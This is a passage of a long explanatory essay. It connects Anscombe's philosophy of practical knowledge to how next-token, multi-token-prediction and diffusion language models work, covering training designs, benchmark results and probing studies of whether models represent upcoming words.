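# Multi-token prediction, diffusion language models and knowledge of one's own upcoming output

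## What is knowledge without observation, and why might a language model lack it?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models predict the next token, add it to the text and repeat. Engineers call these autoregressive or next-token models. In multi-token prediction, developers train a model to predict several future tokens from each point in a text. A diffusion language model starts with a blank stretch of text and fills it in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right.

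Someone who writes a note to a neighbour does not ordinarily learn what she is writing by reading it. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that agents know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves do it. A next-token model seems badly placed to have such knowledge, since its own earlier words come back to it as input. A model that predicts further ahead might be better placed. No published work seems to connect Anscombe's account with these designs.

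### Anscombe's account

Anscombe proposes that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a person's reason for acting. As Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the question does not apply when the person was unaware of doing it, or knows of it only because she noticed. For example, a man who finds out from the squeaking that his shoes are disturbing people in the library is not disturbing them intentionally.

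Anscombe therefore needs a class of facts that people know about themselves without observing them, and her first example is the position of one's limbs. A person can usually say whether her knee is bent without relying on a sign, such as a tingle in the knee. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, describes this as a kind of authority to vouch for a statement without any grounds, even though the speaker can be wrong. Anscombe calls this ability knowledge because the speaker can be wrong. She doesn't use the word for a person's ability to say where it hurts, because she finds no contrast there between knowing and merely thinking one knows.

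Knowledge without observation is harder to explain when it reaches beyond the body. Anscombe raises the difficulty herself with the example of a man painting a wall yellow. The colour of the wall is a public fact, and it seems he can know it only by looking. Yet Anscombe calls it "a mad account" to say that the painter knows only his intention, or the movements of his arm, without observation and sees the rest (quoted in Moran (2004), *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*). Opening a window consists in making movements that get it open, so someone who knows he is opening a window knows that his movements are getting it open.

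Another of her examples is writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, takes her point to be that when she plainly states what she wrote, the statement is not shorthand for one that adds "if my intention is getting executed". If the chalk fails to mark the board, then on Özaltun's reading the writer did not know what she was writing, because there was nothing to know. Teichman holds that she still knew and that only the execution went wrong. Philosophers still find it hard to explain how knowledge can be both "without observation" and "about what really happens", and *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge* (Li, 2026) takes up the problem again.

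Anscombe's own explanation distinguishes speculative knowledge, which comes from its object, from practical knowledge, which is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she takes from Thomas Aquinas. A visitor's knowledge that a wall is yellow is speculative, because the visitor knows it is yellow because it is yellow. Longworth (2019), in *Sharing Non-Observational Knowledge*, calls the two kinds receptive and productive. Anscombe illustrates productive knowledge with a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing the site or getting any reports from it. He can say what the building is like because he decided what it would be like, though she admits that he would need a superhuman imagination.

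So knowledge without observation need not be practical. I can know the position of my leg without observing it, but the leg's position causes that knowledge, so on Longworth's account it is receptive. Moran thinks the limb example is a poor way to explain practical knowledge. A machine could likewise have direct access to its own internal state without having practical knowledge of anything it did.

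Philosophers disagree about what "cause" means here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) interprets it as formal cause, meaning that the agent's knowledge is essential to the event's being that action at all. Without that knowledge, there might be chalk marks on the board, but nobody would be writing "I am a fool". Teichman thinks the important sense is efficient cause, the everyday kind, where one thing brings about another. Efficient causes are easier to look for in a machine, because an experimenter can change a suspected cause and see whether the output changes.

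The best-known example in the book is a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain exactly the same words. If the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be foolish to correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the basket holds margarine, he should correct his record. The shopper's list has the same relation to his purchases even if his wife wrote it and gave it to him as an order. Anscombe borrows a phrase from the Greek philosopher Theophrastus to describe the shopper's error as a mistake in performance, not in judgment. She also applies it to present action, as when a man says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. His statement is false, but he should correct what he did rather than what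 he said.

The contrast also applies to statements about the future. Longworth quotes Anscombe's example of a doctor who tells a patient, in front of the nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. The doctor is expressing an intention, giving an order and informing the patient, not estimating from evidence. Anscombe defines "prediction" broadly enough to cover all of these as well as estimates of the future. An expression of intention differs from an estimate in the justification, if any, that the speaker would offer: a reason for doing the thing rather than evidence that it will happen. When engineers say that a language model predicts text, they mean that it makes an estimate, but an unusual one, because the estimate is then used to produce the text it is about.

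An agent need not know everything that is true of her action. An action is intentional only under a description. Oedipus intentionally struck a man without intending to strike his father, although the man was his father. One action can also have several descriptions that explain each other. A man at a pump moves his arm to pump water, and pumps water to replenish a house's supply. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, emphasizes that the descriptions an agent knows are often broad. I know that I am raising my arm, but not which muscles are contracting. Similarly, a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she starts. Feedback from her muscles takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach her brain, too late to be the source of this knowledge. Whether a language model knows what it is doing also depends on the description.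 It might not know its next word but still know that it is turning down a request.

The senses are still useful to an agent. A painter with his eyes shut, for example, would soon miss the wall. Longworth explains their role with Plato's distinction between a cause and what the cause needs in order to act. Observation may be necessary for carrying out an intention without being the basis of the agent's knowledge of what she is doing. A writer who rereads her last line to keep her grammar consistent does not learn from it what her letter is about.

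### How a next-token model writes

Software first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers. The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a position in the text can take in information from earlier positions and never from later ones. The result at each position is a hidden state, a vector from which the last part of the network computes a prediction. At the final position of the prompt, it turns the hidden state into a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and it converts the scores into probabilities:

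*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting outside the network. A low value concentrates the probability on the most likely candidates, and a high value spreads it out.

The program then picks the next token at random, weighted by the network's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "She opened the", and the network gives "door" a probability of 0.5, "window" 0.3, "letter" 0.1, and all other tokens a combined 0.1. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so "door" gets 0 to 0.5 and "window" gets 0.5 to 0.8. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.62, the next word is "window"; if it is 0.31, the next word is "door". Suppose it is "window". The program appends the word to the input, and the network computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks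 the end of the text or reaches a length limit.

The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a separate step outside the network draws one at random. The network then receives that token as its next input. A user can also turn off the randomness so that the program always picks the most probable token, in which case the prompt determines the whole text.

### The transcript argument

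A person who has just learned how this loop works may well conclude that a language model knows what it is writing only in the way that a reader does. No author seems to have put that conclusion in Anscombe's terms. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. Until the random draw, nothing in a next-token model settles which token comes next.
2. After the draw, the token reaches the network only as input, in the same form as a token that a user typed.
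3. So the network can register what it is writing only by processing the words that it has already written.
4. To learn what one is doing from a record of what one has done is to know it by observation.
5. Practical knowledge does not rest on observation.
6. So a next-token model has no practical knowledge of what it is writing.

If the argument is sound, the model is in the detective's position, except that the purchases he records are his own. A simple example shows why the second premise is appealing. Suppose the model writes "She opened the window", and someone deletes "window" and types "letter". The model continues from "letter", and nothing in the token marks it as a substitute. By contrast, if Anscombe opened her eyes at the blackboard and found a different sentence there, she would say that something had gone wrong.

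The first premise is weaker than it looks. When one token has a probability of 0.999, the draw will almost always select it, and with the randomness off there is no draw at all. That predictability alone does not give the model knowledge, just as a hill's slope may determine where a ball ends up without the ball knowing it. The premise also concerns only the next token, and Anscombe's agents often know their actions under much broader descriptions. A story's next word may be undecided between "door" and "window" as the thing a woman opens, but the network may already be heading toward the same event either way, such as her cat's escape. So the third step needs a further assumption, that the network has no information about its text beyond the tokens so far. However, some researchers have found evidence of upcoming words in the hidden states of ordinary next-token models.

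The fourth premise conflates the two roles that observation can play. If a model already had something like a plan, processing its earlier words might help it carry out that plan, as the painter's eyes help him keep his work on course. Processing those words would not then rule out practical knowledge. But this defence depends on the model having a plan, because a system that has settled nothing in advance has only the words on the page to rely on.

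### What the key-value cache adds

The most direct reply to the argument relies on how these networks pass information from earlier positions to later ones. In each layer, every position computes a key and a value. The value is the content that the position makes available to later ones, and the key works like a label for it. A later position computes a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and takes in a mixture of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Because no position uses information from later ones, the keys and values at "She", "opened" and "the" stay the same as the text grows. Software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

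When the network processes "window", it can use both the earlier words and the results of its own computation at those words, which may include some of what determined the odds on "window". vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in a post on the forum LessWrong, call it a common misconception that language models have no persistent state between tokens. They tested an open model by having it process a response with fixed wording while they added to its hidden states a vector that represented a concept such as bread or music. They then removed the vector and measured the probability the model gave to the answer "yes" when the prompt asked about an injection. The probability rose very slightly after a bare question and much more after a prompt with background on introspection. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the words could not explain the rise. A later position can evidently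 use information that is not in the transcript, so the third step of the argument is false as it stands.

It is unclear how much this helps. vgel and colleagues themselves point out that a provider can discard the cache and recompute it with the same result. In ordinary use, when nobody injects vectors, the tokens and the network's weights fully determine the cache. A second copy of the model that only reads the finished text therefore ends up with the same keys and values as the copy that wrote it. The model would also compute the same keys and values if a human had written the text, so the cache seems to give it a reader's knowledge of the text rather than an author's.

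Anscombe's account suggests an answer, though no experiment has settled the matter. She classifies knowledge by where it comes from and what it does. Two states with the same content can differ in both respects, as the shopper's and the detective's lists do even when they are identical. In the copy of the model that wrote the text, the hidden state at "the" came before "window" and set the probability of that word. The copy that reads the text computes the same hidden state, but that state plays no part in producing "window", because the word is already there.

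Even so, the existence of the cache doesn't settle what information later positions get from it. The entries at "the" are computed before the next token is sampled, so they can contain the probability of "window" but not the fact that "window" was chosen. They may contain nothing about the rest of the sentence. And if later positions do pick up some earlier inner state, their access to it may resemble a person's awareness that their knee is bent, which needs no observation but is still receptive. For practical knowledge, the stored states would have to contain information about the upcoming text, and that information would have to help produce the text.

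Explicit training on future tokens might matter here. Developers train a next-token model by adjusting its weights to make the actual next token more probable at every position in a very large body of text. Its hidden states may also come to hold information about a word ten tokens away, because later predictions draw on earlier positions and training adjusts the computation there too. But this is a by-product, since the training objective doesn't score that information directly. Multi-token prediction directly scores predictions of later tokens. From "She opened the", the model has to give probabilities for the next token and several after it before the program has drawn any of them, so it can't make these predictions by reading the words they concern. A diffusion model can produce a guess for every blank in a passage at once. Either design gives researchers a definite place to look for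 content about words that are not yet on the page, which a next-token model lacks according to the transcript argument. But predicting words early is not enough for knowledge without observation. A detective who had followed the same man for years could list Saturday's purchases on Friday night, but if the man then bought something else, the mistake would still be in the detective's list.

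## How does multi-token prediction work?

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, set out a simple way to train a model on several future tokens, and later researchers have mostly modified their design. They divide the network into a trunk and *n* heads. The trunk contains most of the layers and computes the hidden states. Each head is one more layer on top of the trunk. The first head predicts the next token, the second head predicts the token after that, and so on, and no head receives another head's prediction. A matrix that all the heads share then converts each head's output into scores for the whole vocabulary. For the token *i* places ahead, the probability is:

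*P*(*x*ₜ₊ᵢ | *x*₁…*x*ₜ) = softmax(*U*(*H*ᵢ(*S*(*x*₁…*x*ₜ))))

*S* is the trunk, *H*ᵢ is the *i*-th head and *U* is the shared matrix. Softmax is the exponential formula that turns scores into probabilities.

During training, software gives each prediction a penalty, called the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appears in the text. A next-token model incurs one penalty at each position. A multi-token model incurs *n*, and the software adds them up:

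*L*ₙ = −Σₜ Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ log *P*(*x*ₜ₊ᵢ | *x*₁…*x*ₜ)

Suppose the training text is "She opened the window and climbed out", each word is one token, and *n* is 4. At "the", the four heads predict "window", "and", "climbed" and "out". If they give these words probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.05, the penalties are about 1.2, 1.6, 4.6 and 3.0, for a total of 10.4. A next-token model would have only the first penalty. The software then adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The penalty for "climbed" leads to changes in both the third head and the trunk. After many corrections, the trunk's hidden state at "the" should carry more information about words two, three or four places ahead.

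The extra heads add little to memory use or training time. For each position, a head produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores take up far more memory than the hidden state. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore run the heads one after another, adding each head's corrections to a running total at the trunk and freeing its memory before starting the next. For models with at least three billion parameters (adjustable weights), training took 2 to 9 percent longer than next-token training.

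By default, only the first head is kept when the model generates text. This leaves an ordinary next-token model in which nothing explicitly predicts later tokens, so any lasting effect of the training must be in the trunk and the first head. Developers can also keep the extra heads to speed up generation. In most of their comparisons, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one trunk layer for each extra head to keep the total size equal. In those comparisons, a four-head model without its extra heads generates text with three fewer layers than the next-token model it is compared with.

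### Why predicting further ahead might help

Gloeckle and colleagues speculate that multi-token training works by giving more weight to what they call choice points. These are words that commit a text to a particular continuation, unlike words that make no difference to what follows.

Their example is a sequence that runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, A, B, C, in which every step is easy to predict except the step from 5 to A. After A has appeared, B and C are easy. Before that, they are as hard to predict as A itself. With *n* = 3, the hard step affects the predictions at three positions:

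| Last token read | Tokens to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 5, A | A |
| 4 | 5, A, B | A, B |
| 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C |

One hard step therefore contributes to six terms of the loss when *n* = 3, and to 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n*+1)/2 terms in general. A choice between two synonyms that are followed by the same words contributes to only three terms, or *n* in general, because the synonym is a target at three earlier positions and the words after it are no harder to predict than usual. In next-token training, each kind of choice contributes to one term. With *n* = 3, a choice that changes the following words counts twice as much as a choice between synonyms, and with *n* = 4 it counts two and a half times as much. These ratios only compare the number of terms, which in practice differ in size.

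A second version of the argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let *X* be the next token and *Y* the one after it. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, *H*(*X*|*Y*) is what remains of it once *Y* is known, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the information that the two tokens share. Then:

*H*(*X*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*)

*H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) = *H*(*X*|*Y*) + 2*I*(*X*;*Y*) + *H*(*Y*|*X*)

The first line describes next-token prediction and the second describes two-token prediction. Gloeckle and colleagues set aside the last term, *H*(*Y*|*X*), because it appears again when the model predicts from the next position. The remaining terms are the same as in the first line, except that the shared information counts twice. They also prove a similar identity for the loss, which depends on the model's predictions as well as the text.

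For example, suppose that "He moved to" continues half the time with "New York" and half the time with "Los Angeles". Each of the two tokens has one bit of uncertainty, so the two-token sum is 2 bits, even though either token determines the other. Now suppose that "They bought a" continues equally often with "big house" and "large house". The adjective has one bit of uncertainty and "house" has none, so the sum is 1 bit. The uncertainty about the next token alone is one bit in both cases, so next-token training gives the choice of city no more weight at this position than the choice of adjective.

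But in the city example, before the program has drawn "New" or "Los", the second head's best prediction is a probability of one half each for "York" and "Angeles". Training can lead the network to prepare for both cities but not to settle on one, because nothing in the text so far determines which it will be. So the second head can predict the second token well even if, as the transcript argument assumes, nothing is settled before the draw.

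Grammar gives a better example of a later word that has to be chosen early. Gloeckle and colleagues quote a line by the German poet Friedrich Hölderlin, "Wie konnten auch Worte meiner durstenden Seele genügen?" (roughly, "How could words be enough for my thirsty soul?"). The final verb, "genügen", requires the dative case, which determines the endings of "meiner" and "durstenden". A writer therefore has to choose the verb, or at least the construction, before writing "meiner". Any model that writes good German has to handle this somehow. Gloeckle and colleagues claim that training on the next four tokens makes it easier, because it explicitly encourages the network to represent the later words in advance.

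The researchers also suggest that a network could use information about later tokens to correct its next one. If an early layer has information that a certain token would lead to a bad continuation, later layers can lower that token's probability. Large enough next-token models can do this too, but Gloeckle and colleagues think it develops more easily with multi-token training, and they cite better results on an artificial arithmetic task. This suggestion is the most relevant to Anscombe, since information about the upcoming text would then help to produce it. But it is a hypothesis about what happens inside the network, and the better results could have other causes. For instance, the model may learn more from each page because it gets more corrections.

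### Other designs

DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, used a different arrangement in its model DeepSeek-V3. The extra modules work in sequence, and each one receives the token before the one it predicts. In the example above, the main model predicts "window" from its hidden state at "the". The first module combines that hidden state with the input vector for "window" and predicts "and". A second module would combine the first module's hidden state with the vector for "and" and predict "climbed". DeepSeek-V3 has only one such module, so it trains to predict the next two tokens. DeepSeek multiplied the module's loss by 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens of training and by 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

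The difference matters for self-knowledge. A parallel second head has to predict "and" when the woman might still open a door or a letter. DeepSeek's module has an easier task because it receives "window" as an input and doesn't have to anticipate that word. DeepSeek writes that the training "may enable the model to pre-plan its representations", but its comparisons measure only test scores.

Gloeckle and colleagues also tried connecting their heads in reverse order, so that the network predicts the most distant token first and works back to the next one. This was less useful than parallel heads, even though it seems closer to deciding how a phrase will end before choosing its first word. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, seven-billion-parameter models solved 30.0 percent of the problems on the first attempt after next-token training, 30.8 percent with reversed heads, and 33.8 percent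 with parallel heads.

Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, insert additional tokens, called registers, between the ordinary tokens of the training text instead of adding extra heads. At each register, the network has to predict the token *d* places ahead, with *d* chosen at random for each text. The register carries the position number from which a next-token model would normally predict that token, which indicates how far ahead to predict. Registers can use information from the ordinary tokens before them. Because ordinary tokens never use information from registers, developers can remove the registers when the model writes without changing its other computations. For the small model Gemma 2B, the method adds about 2,000 parameters, compared with about 330 million for three extra heads.

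Blank tokens can also go at the end of the input. Gerontopoulos and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Monea, Joulin and Grave that appends "lookahead" tokens to the text to make the model write faster. The method trains only these tokens and leaves the original weights fixed, so the model processes ordinary text as it did before.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that predicting later tokens exactly is too hard to be a good training task. When they trained a small network with 16 heads, the loss was higher and fell more slowly the further ahead a token was. Their method, token order prediction, trains the network to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. If the method looks *W* tokens ahead, a token that first appears *d* places ahead gets a target score of *W* − *d*, and tokens that do not appear in that span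 get no score. With *W* = 4 and the text "She opened the window and climbed out", the scores after "the" are 3 for "window", 2 for "and", 1 for "climbed" and 0 for "out". Softmax turns these into target weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The method needs one extra output matrix, which developers discard after training.

In their main experiments, Zuhri and colleagues make the window as long as the whole training sequence. But the formula divides the weight by about 2.7 with each place ahead, so the next five tokens, if all different, together receive more than 99 percent of the total weight. In effect, this method also trains the model on the next few tokens.

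The length of the stretch can also vary. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. The model learns to divide the text into segments, and a single extra head predicts every byte in a segment after the first.

### Where it helps

The clearest benefits are in writing code, and they depend on the model's size. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes from scratch on code and tested them on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of Python problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

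| Parameters | MBPP, next token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, next token | HumanEval, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

The smallest models did worse with four-token training, while the largest solved 17 percent more of the MBPP problems and 12 percent more of the HumanEval problems. In a separate test with seven-billion-parameter models, the MBPP score rose from 30.0 to 33.8 with four tokens but only to 30.7 with eight. The biggest improvement came in models that read bytes, where training to predict eight bytes at once raised the score from 19.3 to 32.3, compared with 23.0 for 32 bytes. A token in this data is about 2.7 bytes long, so eight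 bytes are roughly three tokens. The most useful range in both cases was therefore three or four tokens, far less than a writer has in mind when she knows what her letter will be about.

DeepSeek also found gains on code when it trained a smaller and a larger model with and without the extra module, which it removed before testing. Training with the module raised the HumanEval score from 20.7 to 26.8 in the smaller model and from 44.5 to 53.7 in the larger one. This comparison is somewhat more favorable to multi-token prediction than the one above, because DeepSeek added the module without removing any layers. Zuhri and colleagues found much less benefit. After further training on Python code, their seven-billion-parameter model with parallel heads scored one point higher than the next-token model on MBPP and one point lower on HumanEval, with 16 attempts per problem.

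Multi-token prediction has shown little benefit on multiple-choice tests. Gloeckle and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on ordinary prose. Training to predict two tokens made no difference to the average score on six standard language tests, and training to predict four lowered it slightly. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, parallel heads lowered the score of Zuhri and colleagues' largest model from 39.5 to 38.1. In DeepSeek's experiments, the MMLU score rose from 50.0 to 53.3 in the smaller model but fell from 67.5 to 66.6 in the larger one.

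Gloeckle and colleagues reply that such tests are a poor measure of how well a model writes. This is fair, since a model can do a multiple-choice test just by assigning probabilities to the answers. When the researchers fine-tuned their models to write summaries, multi-token training helped slightly. It added an average of about half a point to a 100-point score for overlap with a reference summary, and about 0.3 points when the models had trained on more text.

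However, mathematics also requires the model to write, and the results there conflict. Gloeckle and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems. Two-token training beat next-token training after 200 billion tokens of text but did worse after 500 billion, and four-token training did worse at both points. They suggest that multi-token training helps a model learn step-by-step reasoning from limited data, but hurts once the model has learned it. DeepSeek reports that its GSM8K scores rose from 25.4 to 31.4 in its smaller model and from 72.3 to 74.0 in its larger one. In the experiments of Zuhri and colleagues, parallel heads lowered the largest model's score from 53.5 to 50.8. Predicting the order of tokens instead raised it to 55.6, though this method did slightly worse than next-token training on MATH, a harder set of problems.

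The timing of the training also seems to matter. Gloeckle and colleagues added four-token prediction to Llama 2, an existing next-token model, and saw no significant improvement. They suspect that the new loss disrupts the model too abruptly. Registers may disrupt it less. In Gerontopoulos and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 2B fine-tuned on the original GSM8K problems scored 38.9 with the ordinary method, 40.7 with extra heads and 42.1 with registers. The advantage shrank in a larger model with more data. Llama 3 8B scored 87.3, 86.4 and 87.6 respectively after fine-tuning on their largest set of similar problems.

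### Whose words do the heads predict?

In all of these experiments, the correct answers came from someone or something other than the model being trained. If the training text reads "She opened the window" and the model gives "door" the highest probability after "She opened the", the software penalizes the model and moves on to the next position with "window" in place. Engineers call this teacher forcing. The extra heads therefore learn to predict how text from other sources continues.

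Zuhri and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 and inclusionAI's Ling-V2 as recent large models that use multi-token prediction. DeepSeek trained V3's multi-token prediction module on the same 14.8 trillion tokens of text as the rest of the model. It notes that the model works normally without the module, but users can keep it to generate text faster.

A forecast of other people's text is also a good forecast of the model's own text if the model writes like its training data. But the model's text can differ from that data for several reasons. If a user turns off random sampling, the model might always write "door" after "She opened the", while a second head trained on a corpus would still give some probability to words that usually follow "window" or "letter". Fine-tuning can make a larger difference. Developers might train a model to refuse some requests that people on the internet readily answer.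 If that training didn't include the extra heads, they may still predict the start of an answer when the model is about to refuse.

Developers may have good reason to leave the extra heads out of fine-tuning. Gloeckle and colleagues fine-tuned a four-token model on competitive programming problems and got the best overall results when they first removed the extra heads and trained on the next token alone. Training on machine-written text doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a different model may have written the text. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 partly on solutions generated by its other models.

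A developer could train a head to predict the model's own output by having the model write a large amount of text and training the head on it. The model would write each continuation in full, and the head would have to predict it from each point along the way. An older technique, scheduled sampling, instead replaces some of the tokens in a human text with tokens from the model. Gloeckle and colleagues reject that technique for language because the mixture is often ungrammatical or false.

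The correct answer for the second head would then depend on the model's own probabilities. For any candidate *y*, it is:

*q*(*y*) = Σₓ *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the model's probability that the next token is *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is its probability that *y* follows *x*. In the earlier example, the model continues "She opened the" with "door" at 0.5, "window" at 0.3, "letter" at 0.1 and everything else at 0.1. Suppose it would follow these with "and" 40, 20, 60 and 10 percent of the time, respectively. Its overall probability of writing "and" as the second word is then 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.01, or 0.33. If human authors write "and" there only 20 percent of the time, a head trained on their text should give it 0.2. A head trained to forecast the model's own output should give it 0.33, even if both heads have the same structure and read the same hidden state.

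The second head's predictions would be closer to self-knowledge, at least in subject matter. But training would still correct them to match the text, as Anscombe's detective corrects his list to match what the shopper buys. Similarly, a person can learn from his old letters that he tends to end with an apology, and predict from this that he will do it again.

The developer's choice of which weights to train would also matter. If the trunk stays fixed, the new head can only use what the trunk already computes, so accurate predictions would be evidence that the original model's hidden states already contained information about later words. If the developer trains the trunk too, the training may add that information to hidden states that lacked it.

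## Does multi-token training change what a model represents in advance?

Next-token models already carry some information about words they have not yet written, so any effect of multi-token training comes on top of that. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict one fact from a model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. Suppose a probe receives only the hidden state at "the" in "She opened the" and predicts the word three places later. If it is more accurate than always guessing common words, the hidden state contains some information about that later word.

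Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran this test on three open next-token models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B (32B means 32 billion parameters). They had the models continue 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and saved the hidden states. They then trained a separate probe for each layer and each distance to predict the token that the model went on to write. A prediction counted as correct if the token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better at any layer than guesses from word frequency alone. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information might be in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Still, on ordinary text these models seem to represent little about what they will write beyond the next half-dozen words.

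A next-token model can also predict later tokens without further training. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (Goel, Gagrani and colleagues, 2026) adds a placeholder to the end of the text. Its input vector starts as the average of the vectors for the prompt's tokens, so it stands for no particular word. The network processes it like any other token, and the output at that position serves as a guess at the token after next. After "She opened the", the output at "the" might favour "door" or "window", while the output at the placeholder might favour "and", even though the network has not received the word in between. The program keeps a guess only if it exactly matches what the model would have written without the placeholder.

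In four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, each run of the network produced 1.56 to 1.74 tokens on average, including the one that an ordinary run produces. The method benefits a good deal from making many guesses at once. With one placeholder and 14 guesses, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.63 tokens. One placeholder can add at most one token per run, so the right token was among the 14 guesses about 63 percent of the time. With 29 guesses, the average was 1.73. When Goel and colleagues divided the same computing budget among more placeholders to guess further ahead, the average fell to 1.71 with two placeholders and 1.57 with three.

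They conclude that next-token models have a latent ability to predict several tokens. That seems right, but the placeholder also gives the network an extra position at which to compute. The guess may form only there and play no part when the model writes normally. Similarly, if someone interrupts a speaker to ask how her sentence was going to end, she may work out the answer only because she was asked.

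### Two explanations for the baseline

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two reasons why a hidden state might contain information about later words. In pre-caching, the network computes something for use at a later position, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of this also happens to be useful for later tokens.

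In the sentence "She opened the window and climbed out", the network has to predict "the" at "opened", and grammar is nearly enough for that. If the network also computes at "opened" which things a woman might open, and stores the result for use at the next position, it is pre-caching. At "the", it has to represent that something openable is coming in order to predict "window". That information also makes "climbed" slightly more likely a few words later, so a probe could detect some information about "climbed" at "the" even though the network did nothing there to prepare for it.

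Pre-caching can develop in a next-token model because the prediction of "window", made at "the", uses results computed at "opened". When that prediction is poor, training corrects the computation at "opened" as well as at "the". Wu and colleagues trained what they call myopic models, in which they blocked the corrections to earlier positions, so each position learns only to predict its own next token. If a myopic model predicts text almost as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching can't be contributing much to the ordinary model's predictions.

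On an artificial dataset, Wu and colleagues showed that a network can learn to pre-cache. On natural language, they found that breadcrumbs explained the results better, especially in smaller models, but that pre-caching became more important as models grew. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the hidden states of Gemma 2, then examined which features the map relied on. If pre-caching explained the model's information about later tokens, the map should have relied most on pre-cached features. Instead, the correlation between the map's reliance on a feature and that feature's link to pre-caching was negative at every distance, so the map relied more on features that serve the next token directly. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

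Breadcrumbs would give a model very little of the knowledge that Anscombe's agents have of their own actions. A hidden state that makes "climbed" more likely because the scene involves a window is like a reader's sense of where a story is going. Pre-caching is closer to preparation, since the network computes something for use in later text.

Multi-token training directly rewards a model for predicting later words, whereas a next-token model could acquire information about those words only by pre-caching or by luck. There is good reason to expect more of this information in a multi-token model's hidden states, but the model may not use it to choose its words.

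### Information that a model uses

A probe can predict a model's later output even when the model is not planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the model needs only the last number to continue. Probes can also pick up information that the rest of the network does not use. Ma and Rui therefore distinguish between a representation from which a probe can decode the later word and a causally active site, where replacing the hidden state changes that word.

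They tested both with rhyming couplets. A model receives the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and has to add a second line that rhymes, such as "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break. At that distance, probes on ordinary text had found nothing. With couplets, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme word far better, and even beat probes inside the second line, which are closer to the rhyme. The line break's advantage over the first word of the second line grew with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

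However, "fright" is already in the prompt. The hidden state at the line break may contain a copy of its sound that no later position uses, while the model gets the sound from "fright" itself when it generates the rhyme. To test this, Ma and Rui ran the same model on a version of the line ending in "fear", saved the hidden state at the line break, and substituted it for the one from the "fright" version. If the model uses that state, its second line should rhyme with "fear". They also made the same replacement at the last word of the line. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced the states in all layers at once.

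| Model | Replacement at the last word | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
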